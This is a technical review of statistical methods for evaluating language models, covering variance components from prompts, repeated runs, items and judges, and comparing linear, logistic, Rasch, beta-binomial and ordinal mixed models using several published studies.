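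### What to do about a singular fit

When the software estimates the variance of an uncorrelated slope as exactly zero, deleting the slope changes almost nothing. In another example from *Linear mixed models*, with 16 items, the log-likelihood was −352.9 with or without an item slope whose estimated variance was zero. Whether the zero is believable matters more. With 200 items and ten repeats, a zero item-by-model variance would be good evidence that the same items are hard for both models. A zero estimated from only four language models is very weak evidence about how models in general differ.

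If a mixed model with correlated slopes is singular, the analyst can first remove the correlations. Barr and colleagues note that the coding of the predictor then matters. With model A coded as 0 and model B as 1, the intercept is A's score on the item. The intercept contains d_iA and the slope contains the same quantity with the opposite sign, so the two have a correlation of about −0.37 in the two-model example. Forcing this correlation to zero would misdescribe the data. If the models are coded as −0.5 and 0.5, the intercept is their average, and the correlation disappears if both models' scores vary equally between items.

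Deciding the order in which to remove random effects before seeing the results prevents analysts from choosing the version with the best p-value. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of rule learning in infants across many laboratories, planned to remove slopes for interactions first, then those for laboratories, then those for individual infants, and finally intercepts. The last slope removed would be the one for infants' response to the main experimental contrast. An evaluation could follow the same principle by removing slopes for control variables first and keeping the item-by-model term as long as possible.

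Another option is a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior distribution for each variance. The prior usually keeps the variance estimate away from zero and lets complex models converge. Uppadhyay and colleagues chose this approach partly because many of their combinations had only one observation. However, it does not add information to the data. They acknowledge that with seven models the prior strongly shrinks the slopes, and Bates and colleagues argue that weak priors do not solve the problem of a model that is too complex for its data. When there are too few units to estimate a slope's variance, an evaluator can still insert several plausible values into the formula for the standard error, as with the similarity effect in *DEPART*, and report whether the conclusion holds for all of them.

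## How much prompts, repeats, items and judges contribute

The worked examples use invented variance components to show the arithmetic. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have estimated real ones and published each one as a share of the total variance. These shares differ widely, mostly because the studies varied different things and divided by different totals. Prompts account for 36% of the variance in one study and 1% in another, and the share for repeats ranges from under 1% to well over half.

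### Prompts in a creative task

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 language models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and sent each one to every model 100 times. The models ran at their providers' default settings, so a difference in temperature counts as a difference between models. An automated scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the originality score of a response is the average over its ideas. Fluency is the number of ideas. In lme4 notation, the model is

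`score ~ (1 | model) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | model:prompt)`

| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats (residual) | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Three of the ten prompts raised originality. They instructed the model to "be bold, be weird, be clever", to act as the most creative person on the planet, or to avoid generic ideas. Four others made only minor changes, such as a reordering or some spelling errors, and scored about the same as the baseline. Most of the 36% therefore comes from instructions to be more original rather than from differences in wording. No prompt asked for a larger number of ideas, which is probably why prompts hardly affected fluency.

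The two repeat shares also measure different things, because the originality score is an average over the ideas in a response and the count is not. A response contained 48 ideas on average, so averaging removed much of the random variation in single ideas. If the scorer had rated one idea per response, repeats would almost certainly have accounted for a larger share of the variance in originality.

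Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompt share of originality. They computed it by resampling the repeats while keeping the same ten prompts and 12 models, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from having only ten prompts. A variance estimated from ten prompts has nine degrees of freedom, and its 95% interval runs from about half to 3.3 times the estimate. With the other components held fixed, the prompt share could be between 21% and 66%.

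### Altered wordings on multiple-choice benchmarks

The creative study used only one item, the plastic bottle, so it has no item variance. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used many items and much smaller changes of wording. It altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in 15 ways that should not affect the right answer, including typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, added personas and paraphrases. Two commercial and six open-weight models answered each version once.

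For each model and benchmark, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the right-or-wrong scores in two. One part is the variance between items in their average score over all the alterations, and the other is the average variance within an item. This is equivalent to fitting

`correct ~ (1 | item)`

and attributing the whole residual to prompts. The prompt share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than 25% for the commercial ones. It exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty dominated on the other four benchmarks.

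The prompt share also includes the noise between repeats because each version was answered only once, so Romanou and colleagues call it an upper bound. They assume this noise is negligible because decoding was nearly deterministic. That is doubtful for long answers, which often differ between calls even at temperature zero, and the answers may have been long because the instructions allowed models to reason before choosing a letter.

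Judging by the published accuracies, little of the prompt share comes from shifts in the overall score. The average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, the most sensitive model, ranged from 21.9% with quotation marks around the prompt to 46.7% with a free paraphrase. Its standard deviation across the 15 alterations was 6.9 percentage points, a variance of about 0.005. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.24 when average accuracy is 39%. Shifts in the average therefore make up about 2% of the variance in single answers, although averaging over six benchmarks hides some of the movement. The rest of the prompt share comes from individual items that change between right and wrong, either because the wording affects that item or by chance.

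How much prompts contribute again depends heavily on which alterations count as reasonable. Paraphrasing lowered the average accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by at most 0.4 points and that of the three Qwen models by at most 1.2, but GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost up to 5.7 points. Typos lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by 7.5 to 9.3 points.

### Prediction noise and data noise

Separating the effect of chance from the effect of a prompt's wording requires repeated answers to identical prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used such data to divide the variance of a score into two parts. Prediction noise comes from generating different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from which questions were drawn. Prediction noise and data noise are the W and B used earlier to distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. B is the variance between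 items in p_i, the probability of a correct answer to item i.

In a comparison of two models on the same items, data noise comes only from the item-by-model interaction, while prediction noise comes from both models. Wang measured both kinds of noise for thousands of model pairs and found that prediction noise was usually larger. The last column below converts the published standard errors into variances.

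| Evaluation | Measured size | Data noise as a share of the difference's variance, one answer per item |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 programming problems) | Standard error of about 4 points with one answer per problem, 1–2 points after averaging many | 6–25% |
| MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) | Data standard error usually less than half the prediction standard error | Under 20% |
| SWE-bench Verified, two training runs from one checkpoint | Data standard error about a sixth of the prediction standard error | About 3% |

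The two models on SWE-bench Verified shared a starting checkpoint, so mostly the same problems were hard for both, and there was little data noise. The plots for the other evaluations leave out pairs whose scores differ by more than five standard errors. The figures therefore describe close comparisons, where noise matters most.

Temperature changes how variance is split between prediction noise (within items) and data noise (between items). On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. At a low temperature a model tends to repeat its answers, so p_i, its chance of getting item i right, moves towards 0 or 1. This reduces prediction noise and increases data noise. For a single model with right-or-wrong scores, the two always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the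 model's overall accuracy.

Wang also found that a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p describes the item probabilities well. This distribution puts most items near 0 or 1. It implies that prediction noise makes up exactly half of a single model's variance, the same fraction that Brittlebench attributes to prompts in most open-weight models. Repeat noise alone could in principle produce a share that large at ordinary temperatures. Nearly deterministic decoding should keep repeat noise lower, but the comparison shows how loose the upper bound could be.

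### The small repeat effect in ReasonBENCH

Given this background, *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) attributes a surprisingly small share of the variance to repeats, only about 1%. The study tested 12 models with simple prompting and, separately, GPT-4.1 Nano with ten reasoning strategies, such as searching through many partial solutions or letting the model criticise its own attempts. The six tasks covered arithmetic puzzles, programming, science, question answering and sonnets, with 50 to 109 items each. Each system attempted every task 30 times.

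Potatmitis and colleagues did not fit all the components at once. They added factors in a fixed order, and each factor received credit for whatever variance the earlier ones had left:

1. benchmark and system
2. their interaction
3. item
4. system-by-item
5. repeat, within each combination of benchmark and system
6. number of tokens used

| Source | Strategies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, system, item and their interactions | 68.3% | 71.9% |
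| Repeat | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Tokens | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Residual | 24.8% | 26.7% |

The repeat factor measures whether scores across a whole benchmark were higher or lower in run 7 than in run 8. It corresponds to `(1 | run)`, fitted separately for each system and benchmark. The decomposition has already accounted for every system's average on every item, so whatever remains must come from differences between repeats of the same item. If a system solves a puzzle in 15 of 30 runs, almost all of that variation goes into the residual. The quarter that Potatmitis and colleagues call unexplained is therefore mostly what other studies call repeat noise.

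Even the 1% may be largely due to chance. With N items, independent noise alone makes run averages differ, and those differences account for about 1/N of the variance within items. For the models, that variance (repeats, tokens and the residual together) is 28.1% of the total. With 50 to 109 items, chance would therefore produce a repeat share of roughly 0.3% to 0.6%, assuming that the shares are plain sums of squares. The models' 0.6% is at the top of that range. The strategies' 1.2% is about twice what chance would produce, so there may have been small shifts that affected whole runs.

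ReasonBENCH's temperature results differ from CRUXEval's. Run scores for three strategies varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, though two of the nine combinations of strategy and task gave no information because they always scored 0 or 1. The strategies make many calls in sequence, and some include random choices of their own, so tiny differences have more chances to grow than in one short answer.

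### Small shares and unstable rankings

A ranking can be unstable even when repeats account for little of the variance. Researchers ran eight models three times each on AI4Math, a mathematics benchmark, and found that at least one pair of models changed order in 10 of 12 slices of the results. This is compatible with repeat effects near 1%, because that figure is a share of variance and doesn't measure changes in order.

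Eight models form 28 pairs, and a slice counts as changed if even one pair swaps places. If pairs swapped independently, a 6% chance for each pair would change about 10 slices in 12. This is only a rough guide, because pairs that share a model are not independent, but it shows that nearly every slice could change even if most pairs kept their order. Romanou and colleagues report a similar statistic, in which one alteration of the prompts changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

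Whether two models swap ranks also depends on the gap between their accuracies, and not on the repeat share of total variance. Suppose their true accuracies differ by two percentage points, the benchmark has 100 items, and the variance between repeats of an item is 0.06. The measured difference then has a standard error of 3.5 points from repeat noise, and the weaker model scores higher in about 28% of single runs. Adding a much weaker model would increase the total variance and so reduce the repeat share, but it would not make the original pair easier to separate. In ReasonBENCH, one strategy beat a close competitor on a question-answering task in only 77% of head-to-head runs, even though the repeat share was tiny.

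### Several judges and one text

When language models act as judges, the variance between judges becomes important. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave models from seven providers the same 1,946 transcripts, taken from the question-and-answer part of companies' earnings calls. Each model scored every transcript once at temperature zero on 13 measures, such as sentiment, management clarity and integrity. For each measure, the model was

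`score ~ (1 | call) + (1 | provider)`

On average, the text accounted for 34.4% of the variance, the provider for 33.4% and the residual for 32.2%. The provider component measures differences in how high models score in general. The residual combines disagreement about particular texts with repeat noise, because each provider scored each text only once. All providers received the same prompt wording, so these data contain no prompt variance.

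The averages hide large differences between measures. The text accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment but only 13% in integrity. The lowest share, 4%, was for the number of specific items in a text, such as names, dates and sums of money, divided by its length in words. The models miscounted the words, with some reporting totals as low as a tenth of the true length and one reporting more than twice the true length. Replacing their totals with the correct ones raised the average rank correlation between providers from 0.23 to 0.47.

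The same data look much better when the score is an average over all seven providers. For ranking the texts, its reliability is

text / (text + residual/7)

and for the level of the scores it is

text / (text + provider/7 + residual/7)

These averaged 0.84 and 0.72 across the 13 measures. Integrity was 0.76 for ranking but only 0.51 for levels, which implies a provider share of nearly 60%. So seven judges can agree fairly well on which managers sound more honest but disagree about how honest they sound.

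Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, shows what can happen when a study relies on one scoring tool. The data are 12,933 answers about 20 brands, from three providers, in eight languages and with 15 prompts. A classifier labelled each answer negative, neutral or positive. A neutral answer scored zero, and any other answer scored the classifier's confidence with a plus or minus sign. The model had four random intercepts and no interactions:

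`score ~ (1 | brand) + (1 | language) + (1 | provider) + (1 | prompt)`

| Source | All languages | Without English |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 26.5% | 5.1% |
| Brand | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Provider | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Prompt | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Residual | 69.3% | 91.3% |

The classifier labelled 36.5% of the English answers negative, compared with 0.7% in the other seven languages. One language scoring about 0.3 below seven identical ones would be enough to produce the entire language component. The eight languages are not exchangeable, so a random intercept describes them badly, as it did the five MMLU templates, one of which was broken. A fixed effect for English would estimate the contrast directly.

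The contrast may also come from the classifier. Its developers trained it to judge the sentiment of tweets, and English was the only one of the eight study languages in that training set. Its input also didn't specify which brand an answer was supposed to describe. Żatuchin withdrew an earlier recommendation on how to divide queries between prompts and repeats, partly because the three repeated prompts were for different tasks (a description, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a recommendation) rather than different wordings of the same task.

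Messing projected that tripling both the judges and the prompt wordings on the AILuminate safety benchmark would cut the standard error by 49%, leaving 26% of the variance of the mean. Tripling them leaves the item term unchanged and shrinks the other terms to no less than a ninth of their original size, so items contributed at most about 17% of the original variance. At least a third came from the terms that shrink with both wordings and judges, which are the prompt-by-judge interaction and the residual. These rough bounds assume that the projection followed the formula for several judges.

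### What the percentages divide by

| Study | Score | Factors with their own share | Where repeat noise goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues | Average originality or number of ideas | Model, prompt, model-by-prompt | Its own share |
| Romanou and colleagues | Right or wrong | Item | The prompt share |
| Wang | Right or wrong | Item | Its own share |
| Potatmitis and colleagues | Mostly right or wrong | Benchmark, system, item, their interactions, run, tokens | The residual, apart from run-wide shifts |
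| Boustanifar and Mansouri | Rating of a text | Text, provider | The residual, with provider-by-text |
| Żatuchin | Signed confidence of a classifier | Brand, language, provider, prompt | The residual, with every interaction |

A component's share of the variance can change even if the component stays the same, because the total includes variance from everything else the researchers varied. Adding easy and hard items to the creative task would lower the prompt share without making prompts any less influential. A share can even move in the opposite direction from its component. When Żatuchin removed English from the brand data, the brand variance fell by 47%, but its share rose from 1.5% to 2.2% because the total variance fell by 65%.

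The size of a factor's variance component depends on how widely the study varies that factor. Ten prompts that include requests for weirdness will produce a larger prompt component than ten paraphrases, and models of very different ability will produce a larger model component than models of similar ability. The shares of variance also depend on the score, and they differed between originality and fluency for the same 12,000 responses. For right-or-wrong scores, the shares also change if the analyst works on the log-odds scale.

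The largest discrepancies are between shares of the variance in a single score and shares of the variance in a mean. For Llama 3.1 8B in the altered benchmarks, shifts between wordings were about 2% of the variance in single answers. Averaging over 1,000 items with one wording divides every variance term except the prompt term by 1,000. The wording then contributes about 0.0047 to the variance of the mean and everything else contributes about 0.0002, so the prompt share is 95%. Both percentages are correct, but the 2% is the wording's share of the variation between single answers, while the 95% is its share of the uncertainty in the benchmark score.

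Messing's 70% for MMLU, calculated with answers cut off under the faulty template marked wrong, is a share of the variance of a mean. The 36% from the creative task is a share of the variance of single scores, so the two should not be compared. The April 2026 version of Messing's paper and a later one also break down the safety data differently, and their percentages are comparable only if they are shares of the same variance. If papers published the variance components and the number of levels of each factor, readers could compute whichever share they need.

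### Where the studies agree, by type of task

The evidence on repeats is fairly consistent for reasoning and programming tasks. Chance variation in a model's answers to the same item accounts for about a quarter to a half of the variance in single answers, and for most of the noise in comparing two similar models that answer each item once. Shifts that affect a whole run are close to zero, as the ten-run tests of software agents also suggested, although busy servers and strict time limits could make them larger.

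On multiple-choice questions, fluent paraphrases usually change the average score very little, while typos and stray punctuation can change it by several points. Brittlebench has no repeats, so these results don't show how much of the item-level instability comes from wording. A few repeated calls per version on a subset of the items would be enough to measure that.

In open-ended writing, an instruction that changes what counts as a good answer can matter about as much as the choice of model, while small wording changes hardly matter. The evidence for this comes from tests with only one household object and one automated scorer. When models score texts, they agree more on the ranking than on the scores themselves, and how much they agree depends heavily on what they are scoring. The brand and earnings-call studies both measure what they call sentiment, but one used a small classifier trained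 on tweets and the other used general-purpose language models.

Newer models may change the variance components as well as their shares. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 calls with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. The rank correlation between the two providers' scores rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the ratio of specific items, from 0.68 to 0.73 for management clarity, and only from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment. In ReasonBENCH, the larger of two models in the same family had less variable scores. As accuracy p approaches 100%, the total variance p(1 − p) shrinks, but the share due to repeats may stay the same or grow, because the few items a model still misses may be ones it gets right on some repeats.

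## Scores that are only right or wrong

Most benchmark items are scored 1 or 0, and a linear mixed model treats these scores like any other numbers. It assumes that residuals are normal and have constant variance, and that effects add up without limit. Right-or-wrong scores break all of these assumptions, which harms some results much more than others.

### What the linear model still gets right

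If a language model solves an item with probability p, its repeated scores on that item have a variance of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an item it solves half the time, 0.0475 for one it solves 95% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. The linear model assumes the same residual variance for every item. It also assumes normally distributed residuals, but the residuals on each item can take only two values, 1 − p and −p.

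Using a linear model for right-or-wrong scores does little harm to the estimate of the average score. In the earlier example, a language model answers 70% of 200 items correctly, with a variance of 0.15 between items and 0.06 between repeats. These figures would arise if it solved 116 items every time, 36 items never and 48 items half the time. Repeats of the 48 uncertain items have a variance of 0.25 and repeats of the others have none, so the average variance is 48 × 0.25/200, or 0.06. The standard error of the mean depends on these variances only through their average, so the linear model gets it right even though no single item has a variance of 0.06. With 200 items, the mean is also close to normally distributed, although the scores are not.

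The linear model does much worse on single items. After five repeats, it gives every item's average a standard error of √(0.06/5), or 0.11, from repeat noise. The correct figure is 0.22 for the 48 uncertain items and zero for the rest.

When language models differ greatly in accuracy, a linear model gets some results right and others wrong. Suppose A solves 98% of 200 items and B solves 60%, with one run each. Their standard errors should be 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points, but a linear model with one common variance gives 2.5 for both. The 95% interval for A then runs from 93% to 103%. The standard error of the difference is still correct, because it depends on the sum of the two variances, which pooling doesn't change. But if the fitted model has no item-by-model term, it predicts the same 38-point gap on every item, so on an item that B solves 80% of the time, it predicts a success rate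 of 118% for A.

### The logistic mixed model

A logistic mixed model avoids impossible predictions by working with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, about 1.5 when p is 82% and about 3 when p is 95%, and they have no upper or lower limit. For language model m and item i, the simplest version is

log(p_im/(1 − p_im)) = θ_m + a_i

Here θ_m is the ability of the language model and a_i is the easiness of the item. In lme4, an analyst can fit it with

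`glmer(correct ~ model + (1 | item), family = binomial)`

The score is 1 with probability p_im, so the noise automatically has a variance of p_im(1 − p_im).

The formula has no residual, but there is a hidden one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* sets out the standard way to describe it. Imagine that each answer has an unobserved continuous score,

z = θ_m + a_i + ε

and that the answer is right whenever z is above zero. If ε follows a logistic distribution with a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, this gives exactly the probabilities above. The software doesn't estimate the 3.29. Doubling every term in z would leave all the answers unchanged, so the data cannot determine its scale, and fixing the variance of ε sets the unit of measurement. A language model that answers very consistently therefore cannot show up as a small residual. It shows up as large item effects instead.

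A constant difference in log-odds becomes a smaller difference in percentage points as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose language model A is better than language model B by 1 on the log-odds scale on every item. If B solves an item 50% of the time, A solves it 73% of the time, a gap of 23 points, but if B solves it 95% of the time, A solves it 98% of the time, a gap of only three points. A logistic model describes this pattern with one coefficient, while a linear model needs an item-by-model interaction.

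That interaction still belongs in the standard error of a difference in accuracy. But it is poor evidence that the two language models have different strengths, because A's advantage over B in log-odds is the same on every item.

### The same model in test theory

Psychometricians call the formula with one ability and one easiness the Rasch model, after Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960 for tests taken by people. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses it with language models as the respondents and benchmark questions as the items. Treating abilities or items as random changes the estimates but not the formula for the probability. The logistic models in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* add scaffolds and interactions, and psychometricians would call them many-facet Rasch models.

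In the Rasch model, the number of right answers contains all the information about a respondent's ability. So if every language model answers the same items equally often, their estimated abilities rank them in the same order as their accuracies. The rankings can differ when some language models have attempted harder items than others, and the extra modelling helps in that case.

The Rasch model is restrictive, and test theorists have relaxed it in several ways:

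- The two-parameter model lets some items separate strong and weak respondents more sharply than others. A more able language model still has a better chance on every item.
- The latent space model (LSIRM) gives each language model and each item a position in space and makes success less likely the further apart they are. A language model can then do well on one group of items and badly on another. The mixed-model term `(1 | item:model)` also allows this, but treats every deviation as a separate random draw and doesn't look for groups.
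- The three-parameter model adds a floor for guessing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that even the worst language model should average 25% on questions with four options, whereas a plain logistic curve falls to zero.

The guessing floor matters mainly for weak language models. An accuracy of 30% on a four-option item corresponds to log-odds of −0.8 in the plain model. With a floor of 25%, only 5 of the remaining 75 percentage points reflect ability, and the log-odds are −2.6. At 95% accuracy, the floor changes the log-odds only from 2.9 to 2.6.

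The Rasch model's assumptions can also help check benchmark questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that if the Rasch model holds, every pair of questions should be positively correlated across language models, since more able ones do better on both. A question that strong language models miss and weak ones get right breaks this pattern. Its answer key may be wrong, or it may test something that the stronger language models are bad at.

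### Items that every run solves or fails

An item that every run solves has an observed success rate of 100%, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. If items are fixed effects, the item's estimated easiness grows without limit, and the software stops at a large number with an enormous standard error. The same happens to the estimated ability of a language model that solves every item.

Random item effects avoid this by shrinking each estimate towards the mean. Suppose the items have mean log-odds of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2. An item passed in all ten runs then gets an estimate of about 3.2, or a 96% chance of success, and an item failed in all ten gets about −2.3, or 9%. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed normal distribution, because ten successes in ten runs are likely whether the true success rate is 96% or 99.9%.

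If both language models always solve an item, their difference in accuracy on it is exactly zero, and that zero counts toward the average difference, but the item provides almost no information about their difference in log-odds. Doubling a benchmark's size by adding trivial questions would therefore halve the gap in accuracy but change the gap in log-odds much less.

A logistic model also needs more data than one answer per item from a single language model. Right-or-wrong answers to 200 different items determine only the overall success rate, because items with very different success probabilities can produce the same data as equally difficult ones. Estimating the item variance requires repeated runs or additional language models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* has a similar problem for single cells, because its data rarely include repeated attempts by the same language model and scaffold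 at the same task. When the researchers added a random effect for each cell, its variance was hard to separate from the fixed residual variance of 3.29, though the reliability estimates hardly changed.

### The typical item and the average over items

The intercept of a logistic mixed model describes the typical item but is easy to misread as the average accuracy. If the intercept is 1.5 in log-odds, the success rate on the typical item is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 82%. But if the items' log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, the average accuracy over all items is only about 72%.

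The gap comes from the curve's shape. An item one standard deviation easier than the typical one has log-odds of 3.5 and a success rate of 97%, a gain of 15 points. An item one standard deviation harder has log-odds of −0.5 and a success rate of 38%, a loss of 44 points. Hard items therefore lower the average much more than easy items raise it. To find the average accuracy, the analyst has to average the probabilities over the distribution of items, usually by simulation. A common shortcut divides the mean log-odds by √(1 + 0.346 × item variance) before converting to a probability. It gives 73% here, which is slightly too high.

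Statisticians call the 82% a conditional probability and the 72% a marginal one. NIST's generalized accuracy is marginal because it averages over all similar questions.

The gap can be much larger in real data. In the main model of *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, the intercept is −1.95, which gives a success rate of 12% for a typical task, benchmark, language model and scaffold. The random effects have a combined standard deviation of about 4, mostly from tasks and benchmarks. Averaging over the random effects gives a success rate of about a third. This time the average is higher than the typical rate, because averaging always moves the rate towards 50%.

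Odds ratios have the same complication. Raising the log-odds by 1 multiplies the odds on any given item by 2.7. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, it raises average accuracy from 71.5% to 82.7%, which multiplies the odds calculated from the averages by only 1.9. Both ratios are correct, but they shouldn't be compared. The factor of 52 between the oldest and newest Gemini versions, for example, is a ratio for a given item, and the ratio calculated from average accuracies would be smaller.

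Many readers will find a difference in percentage points easier to use than an odds ratio. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* reports odds ratios for accuracy and uses linear mixed models only for continuous outcomes, such as the similarity between answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also fits a logistic mixed model, but averages over the random effects by simulation and reports differences in the probability of a right answer. Reporting both odds ratios and probability differences would let readers see the practical size of an effect and compare it with effects at other levels of accuracy.

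### How the scale changes the variance shares

In the April 2026 version of the paper, Messing used linear models for the main analyses and checked them with logistic ones on two datasets. In the safety data, three judges decided whether responses were safe, and 94% of the verdicts were "safe". In the ideology data, judges chose between pairs of answers.

| Source | Safety, linear | Safety, logistic | Ideology, linear | Ideology, logistic |
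|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-by-judge | 44.2% | 87.0% | 37.8% | 37.5% |
| Item | 17.9% | 7.2% | 16.7% | 33.0% |
| Item category | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Item-by-prompt | 4.0% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Residual | 28.5% | 1.8% | 39.8% | 19.1% |
| Others | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 2.5% |

Messing attributes the jump in the safety data to the high safe rate, because small differences in probability become large differences in log-odds near 0 or 1. Moving from 94% to 99% adds 1.8 to the log-odds, compared with 0.2 for moving from 50% to 55%.

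The 87% is less precise than it looks. If the fixed 3.29 is 1.8% of the total, the item-by-judge variance must be about 159, and its standard deviation about 12.6. Log-odds of 12.6 correspond to odds of roughly 300,000 to 1. The fit therefore describes judges who almost always repeat their verdict on an item, whatever the wording or temperature, but sometimes disagree with one another. When nearly all the verdicts in a cell agree, a standard deviation of 8 would fit the data almost as well as one of 12, so the data can't determine the share precisely.

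Messing says the check preserves the ranking of the components. In each dataset, item-by-judge remains the largest named component and item remains the second largest. But the residual drops from second to fourth in the safety data and from first to third in the ideology data, and item category falls from third to last among the named safety components. The advice to add judges before prompts holds on both scales, but a decision about extra repeats could depend on which scale the evaluator uses. In a later version of the paper, the ranking also held in a check on MMLU.

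*Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports a similar contrast when scores are low. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark where every language model scored below 10%, tasks account for 23.5% of the variance in the linear model and 76.6% in the logistic one. The residual share falls from 58.4% to 15.0%.

### The case for each model

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* concludes that linear models understate the named factors and overstate noise. It attributes this to the linear residual, which includes the p(1 − p) variance that any right-or-wrong score must have, whereas the logistic model accounts for that variance separately. It also argues that the logistic model handles unbalanced data and scores near zero better.

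"Understate" is only partly fair, because the two percentages measure different things. The 58.4% is a share of the variation in actual passes and failures, and an evaluator needs it to predict the standard error of an accuracy. The 15.0% is a share of the variation in an unobserved score. The logistic scale is better for comparing how strongly tasks matter on an easy benchmark and a hard one, because linear variance components shrink as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, even if nothing else about the tasks changes.

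Messing prefers the linear model because its components are in the units of the score and add up, so the decision study needs only division and addition. A logistic model has no equally simple formula for the accuracy. Messing considers the linear model adequate for success rates between 0.3 and 0.7, where the variance p(1 − p) changes only from 0.21 to 0.25 and the logistic curve is nearly straight. Messing's simulations didn't test rates above 0.9 or below 0.1, so they don't directly support the projections from the safety data, which has a 94% safe rate. Messing calls the gains projected from that data approximate and warns that they don't transfer to data with other rates.

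Even *Agent Evaluation Reliability* switches to a linear model to assess how reproducible the numerical scores are, because those scores are percentages, not log-odds.

Logistic fits have their own problems with sparse data. In five of the nine benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, lme4's logistic model estimated the task-by-model variance as exactly zero, while the linear model put it between 2% and 18%. The ceiling effect described above may explain part of the linear estimates, but a Bayesian logistic fit to the same data gave 2% to 12%, so the zeros are probably too low. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, the logistic fit attributed 0% of the variance to language models and 10.3% to their interaction with scaffolds, while the linear fit attributed 6.2% to language models and 0% to the interaction. The data include 13 language models but only 14 combinations of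 language model and scaffold, so they can hardly separate the two effects. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends fitting several kinds of model and treating disagreement about the largest components as a sign that the benchmark needs more data.

The linear model is usually good enough for estimating the overall accuracy of one language model on a few hundred items, or the difference between two language models. A logistic model is worth using when accuracy is above about 90% or below 10%, when the question concerns particular items, or when an interaction is the main finding. An evaluator can still use a logistic model to plan an evaluation by simulating right-or-wrong answers for each proposed design and measuring how much the average accuracy varies.

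Neither model can recover information that the scores don't contain. In another of Messing's simulations, judges had to rank items by quality. The rank agreement between right-or-wrong labels and true quality was 0.60 when half of the items were in the positive class, but fell to 0.06 when only one in 2,000 was. Comparing items in pairs kept the agreement at about 0.73.

### Modelling the success rates directly

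A beta-binomial model is another option for repeated runs of a single system. It treats each item's success probability as a draw from a Beta distribution between 0 and 1, and the number of successes as binomial. Its variances are on the accuracy scale, so they can be used directly in the formulas for benchmark and generalized accuracy.

The shape of the distribution matters for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For two attempts, the mean and the variance between items are enough. With 70% accuracy and a variance of 0.15, pass@2 is 1 − 0.3² − 0.15, or 76%. For larger k, the result depends on how many items are very hard and how many are impossible. If the language model never solves 36 of the 200 items, as in the earlier example, pass@100 is 82%. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance gives 92%, because it assumes that the language model will eventually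 solve most of the hardest items, but a linear mixed model would treat the two cases alike.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) makes the shape more flexible by mixing several Beta distributions. With five attempts per task, its estimates are close to those from 80 attempts. The paper also applies the method to prompt templates, treating each template's accuracy as a draw from the distribution.

### Graded scores

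Judges often give grades such as incorrect, partially correct and correct, or ratings from 1 to 5. A linear model treats these as evenly spaced numbers, so it assumes that the step from incorrect to partially correct is as large as the step from partially correct to correct. An ordinal model uses only the order of the grades and estimates the distances between them.

Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a conference talk, work through an example with 25 questions about the programming language R. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet answered each question three times, which gives 225 grades at three levels. They used a proportional-odds model:

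log-odds of at least grade c = language model + question − threshold for c

With three grades there are two thresholds, one for reaching partially correct and one for reaching correct. The name comes from the assumption that a better language model multiplies the odds of passing both thresholds by the same factor. In R, the formula is

`clmm(score ~ LLM + (1 | id))`

where `id` is the question and `clmm` is a function from the package ordinal. It is the ordinal counterpart of the logistic model with a random intercept for each item, and the two are the same when there are only two grades.

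A likelihood ratio test found no clear difference between the three language models (p = 0.27). Gemini's odds of a higher grade were 1.01 times those of GPT-4.1, and Claude's were 1.73 times those of GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 got 30% of its answers to a typical question wrong and 40% fully right, an odds ratio of 1.73 would mean that Claude got 20% wrong and 54% fully right.

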